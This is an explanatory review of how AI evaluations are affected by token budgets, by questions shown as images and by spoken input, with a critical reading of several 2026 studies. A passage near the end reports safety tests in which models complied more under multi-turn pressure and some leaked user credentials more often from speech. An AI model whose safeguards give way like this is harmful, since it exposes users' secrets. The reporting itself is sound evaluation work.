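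The share of runs that hit a limit doesn't measure how many were close to a solution. An agent that keeps repeating itself without making progress, as Model E often did, will use up any budget. Model F tended to give up, so only 19% of its failed Cybench runs reached the limit, but its success rate was similarly low.

The models in the study by McFadyen and colleagues made better use of extra tokens. All ten that attempted the shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, twenty times the limit in the joint exercise. The tasks also differed, so differences between the models may not fully explain the contrast. Seah and colleagues warn that a limit that suits these two models could be too low for more capable ones.

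Doubling a budget is also a weak test of whether a model has reached a plateau. A model that gains 10 points per tenfold increase in budget gains only 3 points from a doubling. With ten runs of each of 40 tasks and a success rate of 10%, the standard error of the difference between two budgets is about 2 points, so a 3-point gain could easily go unnoticed. Model E's success rate levelled off well before the limit, which is stronger evidence that it had reached a plateau.

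A tester therefore needs to know both how many runs hit the limit and how steep the curve is there. When many runs hit the limit, the budget is too small if the curve is still rising, but the agents are probably stuck if it has been flat for a long time.

### Simulating small budgets from long runs

Both studies took long runs and worked out which would have succeeded under a smaller limit, instead of running their agents separately at every budget on the curve. This saves computation, because separate runs at 1, 2, 5 and 10 million tokens could use up to 18 million tokens per task, while one run of 10 million covers all four budgets. *OfficeTown* (2026) does the same with turns, and states that its curves summarise existing runs "rather than reruns stopped at each budget".

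Scores at simulated limits depend on how they are calculated. McFadyen and colleagues count a success from the first correct answer. Seah and colleagues compare the limit with the tokens used in the whole run, so an agent that solves a task and then keeps checking its work gets credit only at a higher limit. They also pool runs from the tests with 2.5 and 5 million tokens. At simulated limits between these two values, any run that the harness stopped at 2.5 million has to count as a failure, which makes the curve flatter there than it should be.

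A more basic problem is that the shortcut assumes the agent would have done the same things under the smaller limit. This is reasonable if the agent isn't told the limit. An agent told it has 100,000 tokens may skip a check and submit early, in which case the shortcut underestimates its score. It may also rush and make mistakes, in which case the shortcut overestimates its score.

*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether knowing the budget changes an agent's results. In the main experiment, an open model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, tried to repair errors in 136 short programs, with four runs per program in each condition. The cap was 1,532 tokens, roughly enough for two attempts. Because any added sentence might affect the model, the prompt in one condition contained an unrelated sentence about as long as the budget announcement.

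| Condition | Programs repaired | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap (apart from a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens) | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Cap announced but not enforced | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Cap enforced without notice | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap enforced, unrelated sentence added | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap enforced and announced | 57.9% | 609 |

Compared with enforcing the cap without notice, the score was 4.4 points higher with the announcement and 7.2 points higher with the unrelated sentence, so the gain can't be attributed to knowledge of the budget. The score was 2.8 points lower with the announcement than with the unrelated sentence (95% interval for the difference, −6.2 to +0.7). When the harness announced the cap without enforcing it, the model used six times the stated budget on average.

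For this model, then, the shortcut would have missed little by ignoring what the model knew about its budget, though it would have missed the unexplained effect of adding a sentence to the prompt. More capable agents on longer tasks have more room to plan and may react more strongly to knowing their budget, but they don't necessarily plan well. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked five leading agents to estimate during a task how much more of their budget they would need, and found only a weak correlation (about 0.35) between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget.

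*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps between models' real scores and their calculated best scores when they had to divide one known budget among six problems. The researchers ran each model on single problems at various budgets, then used the results to calculate the best possible division. The model's real score was lower than the calculated one in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject and setting. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved an average of 1.4 of six programming problems when it had no tools and a fifth of the tokens it would normally use, while the calculated best was 3.1. With tight budgets, most models failed mainly because they had used too much of the budget on other problems, and with looser ones they more often stopped too early.

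This tests the shortcut only indirectly, because dividing a budget among six problems is an additional task and the calculation could use results that the model didn't have when it made its choices. A direct test would run the same single tasks under a real, announced limit and compare the scores with those simulated from longer runs.

### Limits that evaluations leave unstated

Readers often can't tell which limits applied to a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on their seven benchmarks, including papers, leaderboards and developers' announcements. Of these, 42 (69%) omitted the token budget, 47 (77%) omitted the time limit, 57 (93%) omitted the turn limit and 28 (46%) omitted the number of answers a model could submit.

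Some of these omissions are harmless. A test in which the model gives a single answer doesn't need a turn limit, and a missing time limit on TerminalBench may mean that the testers used the benchmark's standard one. But the limits that are reported can differ greatly for the same benchmark. The original paper on Humanity's Last Exam allowed 8,192 output tokens, while the developer of Kimi K2 Thinking allowed 96,000 tokens for reasoning alone. On FrontierMath, the budget rose from 10,000 tokens in the original paper of November 2024 to 1 million in tests a year later. A difference between FrontierMath scores from those two dates can therefore come from the hundredfold larger budget as well as from any improvement in the models.

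## Text shown as an image

A model can score very differently on the same questions when they are shown as images instead of typed text, even if the limits and scoring are the same. People often upload photographed worksheets, screenshots and scanned contracts, so a score from typed questions may not predict how well a model will handle their files. Sun and colleagues measured the difference across seven models and seven benchmarks. In their most striking result, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B solved 93.6% of a set of school maths problems when they were given as text and 30.7% when they were given as images.

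### Five ways to present a problem

The maths problems come from GSM8K, a set of 1,319 word problems that take two to eight steps each. Every model received them in five modes:

- **Text:** the typed problem, followed by an instruction to put only the final answer between two markers.
- **Image:** the same words, including the instruction, in black type on a white canvas of 1280 by 720 pixels.
- **Image with typed instruction:** the problem as an image and the instruction as text.
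- **One-pass transcription:** an image and a typed request to copy out its text and then solve the problem, all in one reply.
- **Two-pass transcription:** an image and a request only to copy out its text. The copy then goes back to the model as a new typed question, without the image.

The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model solved.

| Model | Text | Image | Image, typed instruction | One pass | Two passes |
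|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 73.9 | 87.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 94.5 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 75.9 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 66.4 | 96.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 56.9 | 94.8 |

The paper mentions drops of more than 60 points for several models, but only Qwen3-VL-8B drops that much here. InternVL3-8B loses 35 points, and the other five do about as well with images as with text, or slightly better.

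### Separating reading from reasoning

Two-pass transcription helps to show whether a model misread a problem or read it correctly and then failed to solve it. (The same check works for speech, with a transcript of the recording.)

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, write the comparison as a sum:

text − image = (text − copy) + (copy − image)

Each word stands for the model's score in that mode, and "copy" is the score on the model's own transcript. The first bracket is the loss from replacing the original text with the transcript. The second, which they call the reasoning-access gap, is the loss from answering directly from the image. For Qwen3-VL-8B on GSM8K,

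93.56 − 30.71 = (93.56 − 94.77) + (94.77 − 30.71)

62.85 = −1.21 + 64.06

The model did slightly better on its own transcripts than on the original text, so misreading can't explain its 63-point loss. It could read the problems and solve them as text, but it usually failed when it had to answer directly from the image.

The sum can also mislead, because a low score on the transcripts is weak evidence that a model can't read the images. For GPT-5.2, the first bracket is a loss of 28 points and the second a gain of 28. But GPT-5.2 solved 96.5% of the problems from those same images, so something must have gone wrong in the copying step. In a separate check, for example, two other models followed the answer instruction in the image instead of copying the text in 15 of 300 attempts.

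Pixtral-12B has the opposite problem. It solved 3.8% of the original problems but 55.1% of the copies it made of them. A copy can't contain more information than the original, so something else about the second question must have helped, perhaps a difference in the instructions for answering.

### Answers without working

Qwen3-VL-8B's replies averaged 618 characters in text mode and 32 in image mode. On GSM8K, they averaged about 122 words in text mode and 4 in image mode.

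In one problem, a hiker covers 4 miles of a 12-mile trail in the first hour and 2 miles in the second, and wants to average 4 miles per hour overall. That leaves 6 miles for the third hour, so the answer is 6 miles per hour. The model wrote out these steps and got the right answer when the problem was typed, but answered only "12" when it was shown as an image.

Written steps stay in the context, so a model can use each result in the next step. Without them, the model has to do all the arithmetic before it writes the answer. This explains why a model that reads the text in an image well can still fail to answer the question it contains, and why its performance recovers when it gets its own transcript as a typed question.

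Sun and colleagues tested the explanation by adding the sentence "Please think step-by-step" to the image. Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 30.7% to 87.0%, closing about 90% of the gap without any training. This is the best evidence that most of this model's drop in score came from not writing out its working, although the two sets of runs differed somewhat in how the researchers generated the replies and rendered the images.

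The sentence raised Pixtral-12B's score on images from 8.1% to 73.2%. Pixtral-12B had solved only 3.8% of the typed problems, so it probably needed the added sentence there too. Qwen2.5-VL-7B may be a similar case, since it scored about 20% in every mode but 40.4% with the added sentence. A small modality gap can therefore mean that a model fails equally in both modalities.

Only one of the two models with a large gap on GSM8K clearly fits Sun and colleagues' claim that the loss of reasoning is the root cause of the modality gap. The other, InternVL3-8B, wrote slightly more from images than from text (142 words against 131) and still scored 35 points lower on images. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, it wrote 122 words from images and 5 from text, and scored 26 points lower on images. Many of the extra words were copied from the question. Asking for steps raised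 its GSM8K score on images from 42.5% to 70.6%, so it may have needed better working, though not necessarily more of it. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence doesn't fully establish the cause.

### The kinds of errors

Sun and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort 4,195 wrong answers into categories that human annotators had reviewed. Calculation mistakes made up 11.1% of the errors in text mode and 16.7% in image mode, while the shares of factual and reasoning errors hardly changed. They conclude that images leave a model's knowledge and logic intact but suppress the written steps that would catch arithmetic mistakes.

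The figures support this less well than they seem to. Models that fail more maths problems when the problems are shown as images add more maths errors to the image group, which raises the share of calculation mistakes even if the mix of errors on each benchmark stays the same. When the team compared the shares within each pair of model and benchmark, the increase in calculation mistakes was no longer statistically significant, though differences in format errors and incomplete answers remained.

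A model's reasoning may be worse with images even if reasoning errors make up the same share of its errors. If it makes 100 errors with text and 200 with images, and a fifth of each are reasoning errors, it makes 20 reasoning errors with text and 40 with images. GPT-5.2 and the human annotators also disagreed on how to classify a quarter of a sample of 50 errors, and factual errors and reasoning errors were the hardest to tell apart. The experiment with the added sentence is much stronger evidence, because it changed the behaviour and measured the result.

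### Fonts, image size and the place of the instruction

A model can score very differently on two images that contain the same words. Sun and colleagues compared their standard font with a monospaced one, a handwriting font and a version with inverted colours. Font alone changed accuracy by up to 47 points, and the handwriting font lowered it the most.

Misreading probably isn't the only reason. On a sample of 50 school science questions in the handwriting font, InternVL3-8B miscopied only about 2% of the words but answered just 68% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% on the full set in the standard font. But one misread number or missing "not" can change an answer, so a low rate of wrong words doesn't rule out misreading.

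The size and shape of the image also affect accuracy. Most of the models kept their accuracy at half the original resolution and got much worse below that, while InternVL3.5-8B was hardly affected. On a different set of maths problems, Lau and colleagues found that four models scored 2 to 5 points lower when the image had to be square.

The largest effect in the GSM8K table comes from moving the answer-format instruction from the image to the typed message. Qwen2.5-VL-32B solved 94.9% of the problems when the instruction was in the image and 4.5% when it was typed. The typed message also told the model to follow the instruction in the image, although the image now contained only the maths problem.

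The paper doesn't explain this drop of 90 points. The model may have given its answers in a form that the scoring program didn't recognise. In the same mode, it did well on multiple-choice questions (75.5% on MMLU), where an answer is a single letter, and badly on Python tasks (22.6%, compared with 86.0% when everything was in the image). It may instead have skipped its working, but this is less likely to explain a score of 4.5%, because Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model of the same family, usually skipped its working and still got 31% right.

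Sun and colleagues published two sets of scores for one-pass transcription, and the differences between them also suggest that technical details had large effects. InternVL3-8B, Pixtral-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B all have 0% on GSM8K in one set and between 66% and 76% in the other. The models were the same, so the difference must come from how the researchers ran or scored the test. Until someone reads Qwen2.5-VL-32B's replies, the 4.5% shouldn't count as a measure of its ability.

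### Real pages and screenshots

Most text that people show to a model isn't on a plain white canvas, so Sun and colleagues ran a more realistic test using QASPER, a set of questions about scientific papers. They gave models either the typed text of the whole paper or images of its PDF pages. All six models did better with the page images. GPT-5.2's score rose from 51.9% to 77.3%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose from 30.5% to 64.4%.

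The researchers think models do well on real pages because their training data included many similar documents. To check this, the researchers also turned the typed text of the papers into plain images.

| Model | Typed text | Plain images | PDF pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 51.9 | 70.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.7 | 71.4 | 76.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 44.0 | 44.6 | 54.4 |

Nearly all of InternVL3-8B's gain depends on how the real page looks. The other two models get most of their gain from plain images, so their scores on typed text seem to be unusually low for some other reason, which the paper doesn't identify.

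The result also depends on the scoring. The percentages come from GPT-5, which judged whether each answer matched the reference. The paper also reports a score based on shared words, on which GPT-5.2 gains only 4 points from PDF pages and InternVL3-8B loses 5. Counting shared words penalises correct answers that are longer or worded differently, so the judge is probably the better measure. But an advantage that shrinks this much or reverses when the scoring changes is not yet good evidence that models read pages better than text.

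The other realistic test used 100 questions from SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia, with screenshots of the relevant pages. According to the paper's text, models did better on real screenshots than on plain images, again favouring realistic pages. But the paper's detailed results show the opposite for SQuAD, with models scoring about 5 points higher on plain images on average. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 95.0% with typed passages, 85.5% with screenshots and at least 95.5% with plain images.

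The screenshots don't always contain the same text as the typed passages, which may explain their lower scores. In the paper's example, about the names of an 18th-century war, the two versions word the same facts differently, presumably because someone edited the Wikipedia page between the two versions. Some screenshots also include pictures or cut-off tables that the passages lack. The typed passages and screenshots can therefore differ in content as well as format, so comparing their scores doesn't isolate the effect of format. The plain images reproduce the passages, and Qwen3-VL-8B shows little or no loss on them.

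### The gap when models are told to reason

Lau and colleagues included an instruction to reason in every version of their test. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and repeated each experiment three times.

| Model | Text | Own transcript | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
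| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 |

Qwen3-VL-8B lost less than 5 points on MATH-500, compared with 63 on GSM8K, although the MATH-500 problems are much harder. This is most likely because it now wrote out its working for images as well. But all four models still lost points, and misreading doesn't explain the loss, since they did about as well on their own transcripts as on the original text. Lau and colleagues found that the loss also persisted after they accounted for the length of the replies.

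They also support their case with a less convincing figure. Of the 144 problems that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong from images in one run, it had transcribed 133 (92%) correctly. But it had transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly, so most of its errors would be on those problems anyway. It also gets about 122 of the 500 problems wrong when they are given as text, so many of the 133 errors are probably unrelated to the image. It got 11 of the 16 problems it misread wrong, compared with 27% of those it read correctly. Misreading clearly does harm, but it is too rare to explain many of the errors.

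### Training models to reason from images

A model that can solve a problem given as text can learn from its own solution to solve the same problem given as an image. Sun and colleagues collected solutions with correct final answers that Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B wrote when given problems as text. They paired each solution with an image of its problem and trained each model to write its own solutions when shown the images. Training a model on its own outputs in this way is called self-distillation.

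After training on about 7,000 GSM8K problems, Qwen3-VL-8B solved 92.7% of the test problems as images and 94.1% as text, which reduced the gap between the two formats from 63 points to 1.4. Its replies to images grew from 4 words to 110. InternVL3-8B's gap fell from 35 points to 0.2. The training also reduced the gap on MMLU, which has a different kind of question, from 7.4 to 2.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 25.9 to 7.2 for InternVL3-8B.

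Self-distillation nearly closes the gap between typed text and text shown as an image on the kind of problem used in training, and narrows it elsewhere. Part of the effect comes from the models writing out more of their reasoning in general. On typed MMLU questions, InternVL3-8B's replies grew from 5 words to 120, and its score rose from 59.8% to 75.2%. These results come from one training run for each combination of model and data.

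Lau and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train each model only on problems that it had solved as text but failed as images. In this method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training reinforces those with a correct result. Qwen3-VL-8B's score on MATH-500 images rose from 70.9% to 82.4%, higher than its original 75.5% on text.

The gap may remain, because the trained model may also have improved on typed problems. When the researchers trained another copy of the model on typed versions of the same problems, its score on images rose to 79.3%. Training without images therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the first copy's improvement. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it produced only about a third, so some models do seem to need practice with images.

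### Reasoning models and newer models

If models do worse on text shown as an image mainly because they leave out their working, the gap should be smaller for reasoning models, which learn in training to work through a problem before they answer. Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) compared 42 models in *TokenSwap* and found an average gap of 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for the others. Asking ordinary models to think step by step did not reliably narrow the gap.

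However, these figures measure a different gap. Hua and colleagues took 1,516 MMLU questions and replaced words such as "cards" or "gas tank" with pictures of those things, using about 4.6 pictures per question. The gap was much smaller when they used images of the words instead, so most of the loss came from difficulty recognising the pictures. This may be why asking for reasoning steps helped so little here but so much on GSM8K.

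Some of the pictures were also ambiguous. Two people who had to identify the intended concept chose correctly for 92% and 89% of the pictures, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. If each picture independently has about a 90% chance of being clear, a question with 4.6 pictures has only about a 62% chance that all of them are clear. The surrounding words help, and a model may not need every picture, but part of the measured gap probably comes from lost information. Ambiguous pictures are a weaker explanation for the difference between reasoning models and others, since both kinds saw the same pictures.

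GPT-5.2 and InternVL3.5-8B showed no loss on GSM8K when the questions were given as plain text in images. But GSM8K is easy for such models, and a gap may appear only on harder questions. Lau and colleagues tested three recent models on MATH-500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | GPQA Diamond, text | GPQA Diamond, image |
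|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7 | 94.0 | 76.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 95.9 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 77.8 |

The average loss is 2.5 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on GPQA Diamond. Scores near 97% on MATH-500 leave little room for a larger drop in accuracy, though the number of errors nearly doubles for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B. The comparison for these three models covers only text and images, not the models' own transcripts, so it doesn't show whether they lose points on GPQA Diamond because they reason less well from images or because they misread formulas and chemical notation.

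## Spoken input

A question read aloud loses the line breaks, numerals and answer letters that a photograph of it would keep. "(x + 1)²" and "x + 1²" can sound the same, and an email address becomes a string of words and letters. The listener also has to work out where one answer option ends and the next begins. Speech adds other information, such as the speaker's apparent age, accent and mood, and any noise in the room.

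Only a model that receives the sound itself can use this extra information, so its answers to typed and spoken questions may differ for good or bad reasons. A modality gap is a weakness in the model when only the words matter, as in a maths problem, because both versions should get the same answer. But if a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb, the child's voice is a good reason to answer differently.

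In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared speech and text input in four open models. All four scored lower with speech on two benchmarks where only the words matter. On 2,420 questions where intonation, emotion or background sound can affect the right answer, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with speech than with text and MiniCPM-o scored 26.9 points higher, though part of these gains came from how the models formatted their answers.

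### The gap on identical words

The gap is much larger on problems that take several steps of reasoning. In *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the gap on six tests of knowledge and common sense and on three levels of maths. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Six general tests | Elementary maths | High-school maths | College maths | Maths average |
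|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 3.1 | 7.9 | 18.7 | 32.6 | 19.7 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 3.5 | 16.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 29.2 |
| TextPro-SLM-7B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.5 | 10.9 | 5.0 |

The college problems were hardly any harder than the others as text. The text model used for comparison solved 82.1% of the elementary problems, 81.3% of the high-school ones and 80.4% of the college ones. TextPro-SLM, which Cui and colleagues built, transcribes the speech and then gives its language model the transcript and one vector that summarises how the speaker sounded. It lost only 10.9 points on the same spoken college problems, so the recordings must still contain most of what a model needs, though formulas may lose more information than ordinary sentences do when someone reads them aloud.

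The average gaps on the six general tests are low partly because of one test, on which Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 4.8 points higher with speech than the text model did with text, and Kimi-Audio-7B scored 14.8 points higher. Without that test, their average gaps are 4.7 and 7.1 points, so the increase on maths is somewhat smaller than it looks but still large.

The typed and spoken scores also come from different models. The typed score is from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the text model behind both Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Kimi-Audio-7B, so each gap includes any ability the speech model lost while learning to process speech. The 512-token limit on maths answers could also widen the gap if the models write longer solutions to spoken problems.

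Hsu and colleagues avoided the first problem by giving the same model each question in both text and speech. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 3.3 points lower with speech on MMLU questions and 12.8 points lower on four kinds of problem from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Most of the second drop came from problems in which people make claims about who is lying and the model has to follow the chain of claims. In a separate run, accuracy on these problems fell from 89.6% with text to 52.0% with speech, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Accuracy on navigation problems was 58.0% in both formats.

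Misheard words explain only part of this. Of 178 reasoning problems that the model got right as text but wrong as speech, a separate transcriber transcribed 123 correctly. Giving the model a transcript instead of speech raised its score on these reasoning tasks by 7.5 points. It lowered the score on the MMLU questions by 11 points, even though the transcriber made fewer mistakes on them. Something else about the transcribed questions, perhaps their format, must have caused the drop.

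### Similar representations, different answers

A language model processes its input in a stack of layers, 28 of them in Qwen2.5-Omni. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's, and the last layer determines the next token. Hsu and colleagues compared how the layers process spoken and typed questions.

They matched stretches of sound to the corresponding text tokens. For each layer, they then made a table of how similar every two positions were in the spoken version, and another for the typed version. Their measure of agreement between the tables, called CKA, is

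CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ × ‖L‖)

where K and L are the two tables after centring, ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The value is 1 if the tables are proportional to each other. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, it was low in the early layers and high across a broad band of middle layers. By then, the models represented the spoken and typed questions in similar ways.

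The answers still differed between text and speech. Of 1,000 reasoning problems, Qwen2.5-Omni got 233 right only as text and 107 right only as speech. To follow how an answer forms, the researchers treated each layer as if it were the last and calculated a margin, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. In the last six layers, the average margin was 0.135 higher with text for the problems the model got right only as text, and 0.230 higher with speech for those it got right only as speech.

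Some difference of this kind is almost bound to appear, because the researchers sorted the problems by the final answer and the last layers produce that answer. The result shows where the two versions separate but not why. It does show that making the representations more alike in the middle layers may not be enough to close the gap. (Qwen2-Audio, which lost 43 points on the MMLU questions, never developed a clear band of similarity, so its problem seems to begin earlier.)

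One possible cause is attention, the weights a model gives to earlier tokens. A spoken question takes more tokens than a typed one, and Qwen2.5-Omni spread its attention more thinly over them. In the last six layers, it typically took 3.7 times as many tokens to account for 90% of the attention with speech as with text.

To test whether this matters, Hsu and colleagues concentrated the model's attention on fewer of the speech tokens in its last six layers, while keeping the recording and the number of tokens fixed. They labelled the two possible answers X and Y. Concentrating the attention strengthened the model's preference for one label over the other, with both ways of assigning the labels and both orders of the instructions. Spreading out the attention on typed questions weakened the preference in all four combinations.

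The experiment shows that late attention affects how decisively the model chooses. It doesn't show that the change makes the model choose correctly, because the measure doesn't take into account which label is right. The model's choices also often changed when the researchers swapped the labels, which makes the experiment unreliable for studying correctness.

A simpler change, playing the recordings 1.2 times as fast, led the model to solve 61 of the 178 problems it had got wrong only when they were spoken. But overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, so it must also have turned many right answers wrong. These experiments used open models of about 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

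### Turning text tests into speech

Nearly all the recordings in these studies are synthetic. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, a safety report from August 2024, describes the basic method. OpenAI converted existing text tests into audio with a text-to-speech program, played the audio to the model and in most cases scored only the text of its replies. This method reuses the text tests' questions, reference answers and scoring tools, and lets researchers compare each spoken question with its typed version.

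The system card also lists limitations of the method. Equations and code are awkward to read aloud, synthetic voices may not represent real users' accents or the background noise around them, and scoring the text does not detect faults in the model's voice.

In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), three people compared real recordings with synthetic versions of the same words. All three noticed that the synthetic versions lacked background sounds and had a steadier pace. Two noted the absence of breathing and microphone noise, and two found the emotion flatter.

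Using a synthetic voice instead of a human one seems to make little difference for questions where only the words matter. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) compared a synthetic voice with three human speakers on 100 school maths problems. GPT-4o-mini's audio version got 95% right with the synthetic voice and 95.7% on average with the human ones, and Qwen2-Audio-7B got 47% and 49%. But people reading out a finished question don't hesitate, correct themselves or talk over the model, so the human recordings, like the synthetic ones, lack much of what makes real speech difficult.

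Quality checks can also make a synthetic test easier than real use. For *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) discarded every clip in which a transcriber got more than 5% of the words wrong. This removed 9.2% of the clips with African English accents and 6.8% of those with Indian English accents, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for varieties of Chinese. The check ensures that the remaining clips are intelligible, but it removes accented speech that a voice assistant might also mishear.

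### Safeguards for spoken requests

*VoxSafeBench*, from April 2026, tests whether safeguards that work for text also work for speech. Its 22 tasks are in English and Chinese. In one part, the risk is in the words themselves, and the model receives each request as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds.

Models' refusals of harmful requests mostly carried over from text to speech. In English, Gemini-3-Pro refused spoken requests more often (92.1%) than typed ones (82.5%). When the user instead pressed for compliance over several turns, most models refused less than 15% of typed requests. They refused somewhat more often when the requests were spoken, perhaps because their replies to speech tended to be shorter.

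The pattern was different for private information. The table gives the percentage of requests in which a model repeated a credential, such as an account number or an access key for a computer service.

| Model | Text | Clean speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 23.9 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 68.5 | 89.8 | 90.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 72.6 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.8 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
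| Mimo-Audio | 81.2 | 74.9 | 75.6 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that text safeguards for credentials don't transfer reliably to speech, but speech increased leaks only in the two Gemini models. The open models leaked slightly less with speech, though they already had little protection with text. Failure to recognise sensitive information doesn't explain the leaks, since Gemini-3-Flash identified 98% of the credentials in clean English speech as sensitive and still leaked 89% of them.

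"Leak" is also defined strictly here. The user supplies the credential and asks the model to repeat, format, check or save it, and the model must leave it out of its reply. An assistant would fail if it read an account number back to a caller for confirmation. The strict definition affects how alarming the rates are, but not the difference between text and speech, because the same rule applies to both.

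In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compared typed and spoken requests to assistants in wearable devices such as smart glasses. Each of their 2,902 harmful requests came with a video clip of 3 to 10 seconds from the user's point of view. The model received the request as text or in a synthetic voice, then had to identify what the user wanted to do and what harm could result. GPT-4.1 judged whether the model had understood both.

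Eight of the nine models understood fewer requests when they were spoken. The drop was 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Flash (from 72.1% to 70.7%), 1.6 for Muse Spark 1.2 and 12.3 for VITA-1.5 (from 26.0% to 13.7%). Qwen2.5-Omni-7B instead rose from 43.3% to 46.9%, mainly because it was better at identifying what the user wanted. With 2,902 requests, the 3.6-point rise is probably not due to chance, but the paper doesn't explain it. The same model did much worse on spoken maths, so a model's modality gap on one kind of task may not hold for another.

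The comparison measures understanding, not refusal. Han and colleagues found that, across all models, spoken requests were refused 50% of the time when the model understood them and 24% when it didn't. Poorer understanding of speech might therefore lead to more harmful answers, but a direct test would have to compare how often models refuse the same requests as speech and as text.

### When the voice should change the answer

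In the other part of *VoxSafeBench*, the words are harmless and any risk comes from who is speaking, how they speak or where they are. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, or someone asks about a stigmatised illness while other people talk nearby. The model's instructions include a reminder that such factors may matter, but don't specify which of them applies.

But a different voice doesn't always justify a different answer. In some tasks, two equally qualified job candidates differ only in voice, and the model should ignore that difference. Testers have to decide in advance which features of a voice may affect the answer, because counting how often the answer changes can't distinguish good judgement from prejudice.

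A model that ignores a child's voice may not have recognised that the speaker is a child, or may have recognised it without adapting its answer. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues also asked each model directly whether the speaker was a child or an adult. Qwen3-Omni was right 90% of the time, but it took the child's age into account in only 0.5% of its ordinary answers. Gemini-3-Pro recognised the child 83% of the time and took the age into account 39.5% of the time, or 85% when the researchers added a written note that the speaker was a child. Gemini-3-Pro could evidently adapt its answers to a child and could usually recognise one by voice, but it often failed to do both in the same answer.

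Anger was harder to take into account. Gemini-3-Pro did so in only 32% of its answers even when given a written note that the speaker was agitated, and in 16% when given the voice alone. Weaker models such as Mimo-Audio often failed to recognise a child's voice in the first place.

An answer gets credit only if it mentions the relevant feature. These rates may therefore understate how often the models respond safely, because a cautious answer that would suit anyone gets no credit. Synthetic voices probably don't explain the low rates. When three adults recorded the same scripts for four kinds of task, average scores changed by at most 3.2 points. The researchers didn't repeat this check with real children.

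Han and colleagues also found that the speaker's apparent age had little effect on how often a model answered unsafely. They put 290 of their harmful requests to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B in five synthetic voices, two of them children's. For each voice, between 68% and 72% of the answers were unsafe. For requests that could harm the speaker, the share was 81% with both children's voices, no lower than with the adult voices.

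### Accents, noise and interruptions

On a phone call, the model also has to decide when to speak. The newest voice models are "full-duplex", meaning they can listen and talk at the same time. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them as customer-service agents on 278 tasks for a shop, an airline and a phone company. A task counts as solved if the company's database ends up in the right state and the agent has given the caller the required information.

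The voice models solved 31% to 51% of the tasks with clear American speech, and 26% to 38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. The paper compares these results with GPT-5's 85% on typed versions of the tasks, but most of that difference may have little to do with speech. GPT-5 can reason at length before it replies, while a voice model has to answer within about a second. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason first, solved 54%, only 3 points more than the best voice model did with clear speech. Measuring the modality gap would require giving the typed tasks to the same voice models.

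The effects of accents and noise are better established because these comparisons use the same model and the same tasks. The table shows the percentage of the 114 shop tasks that each company's model solved.

| Caller's speech | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear American speech | 45 | 71 | 48 |
| With noise | 40 | 67 | 46 |
| With varied accents | 44 | 60 | 30 |
| With interruptions and asides | 33 | 57 | 52 |
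| With all three | 30 | 45 | 39 |

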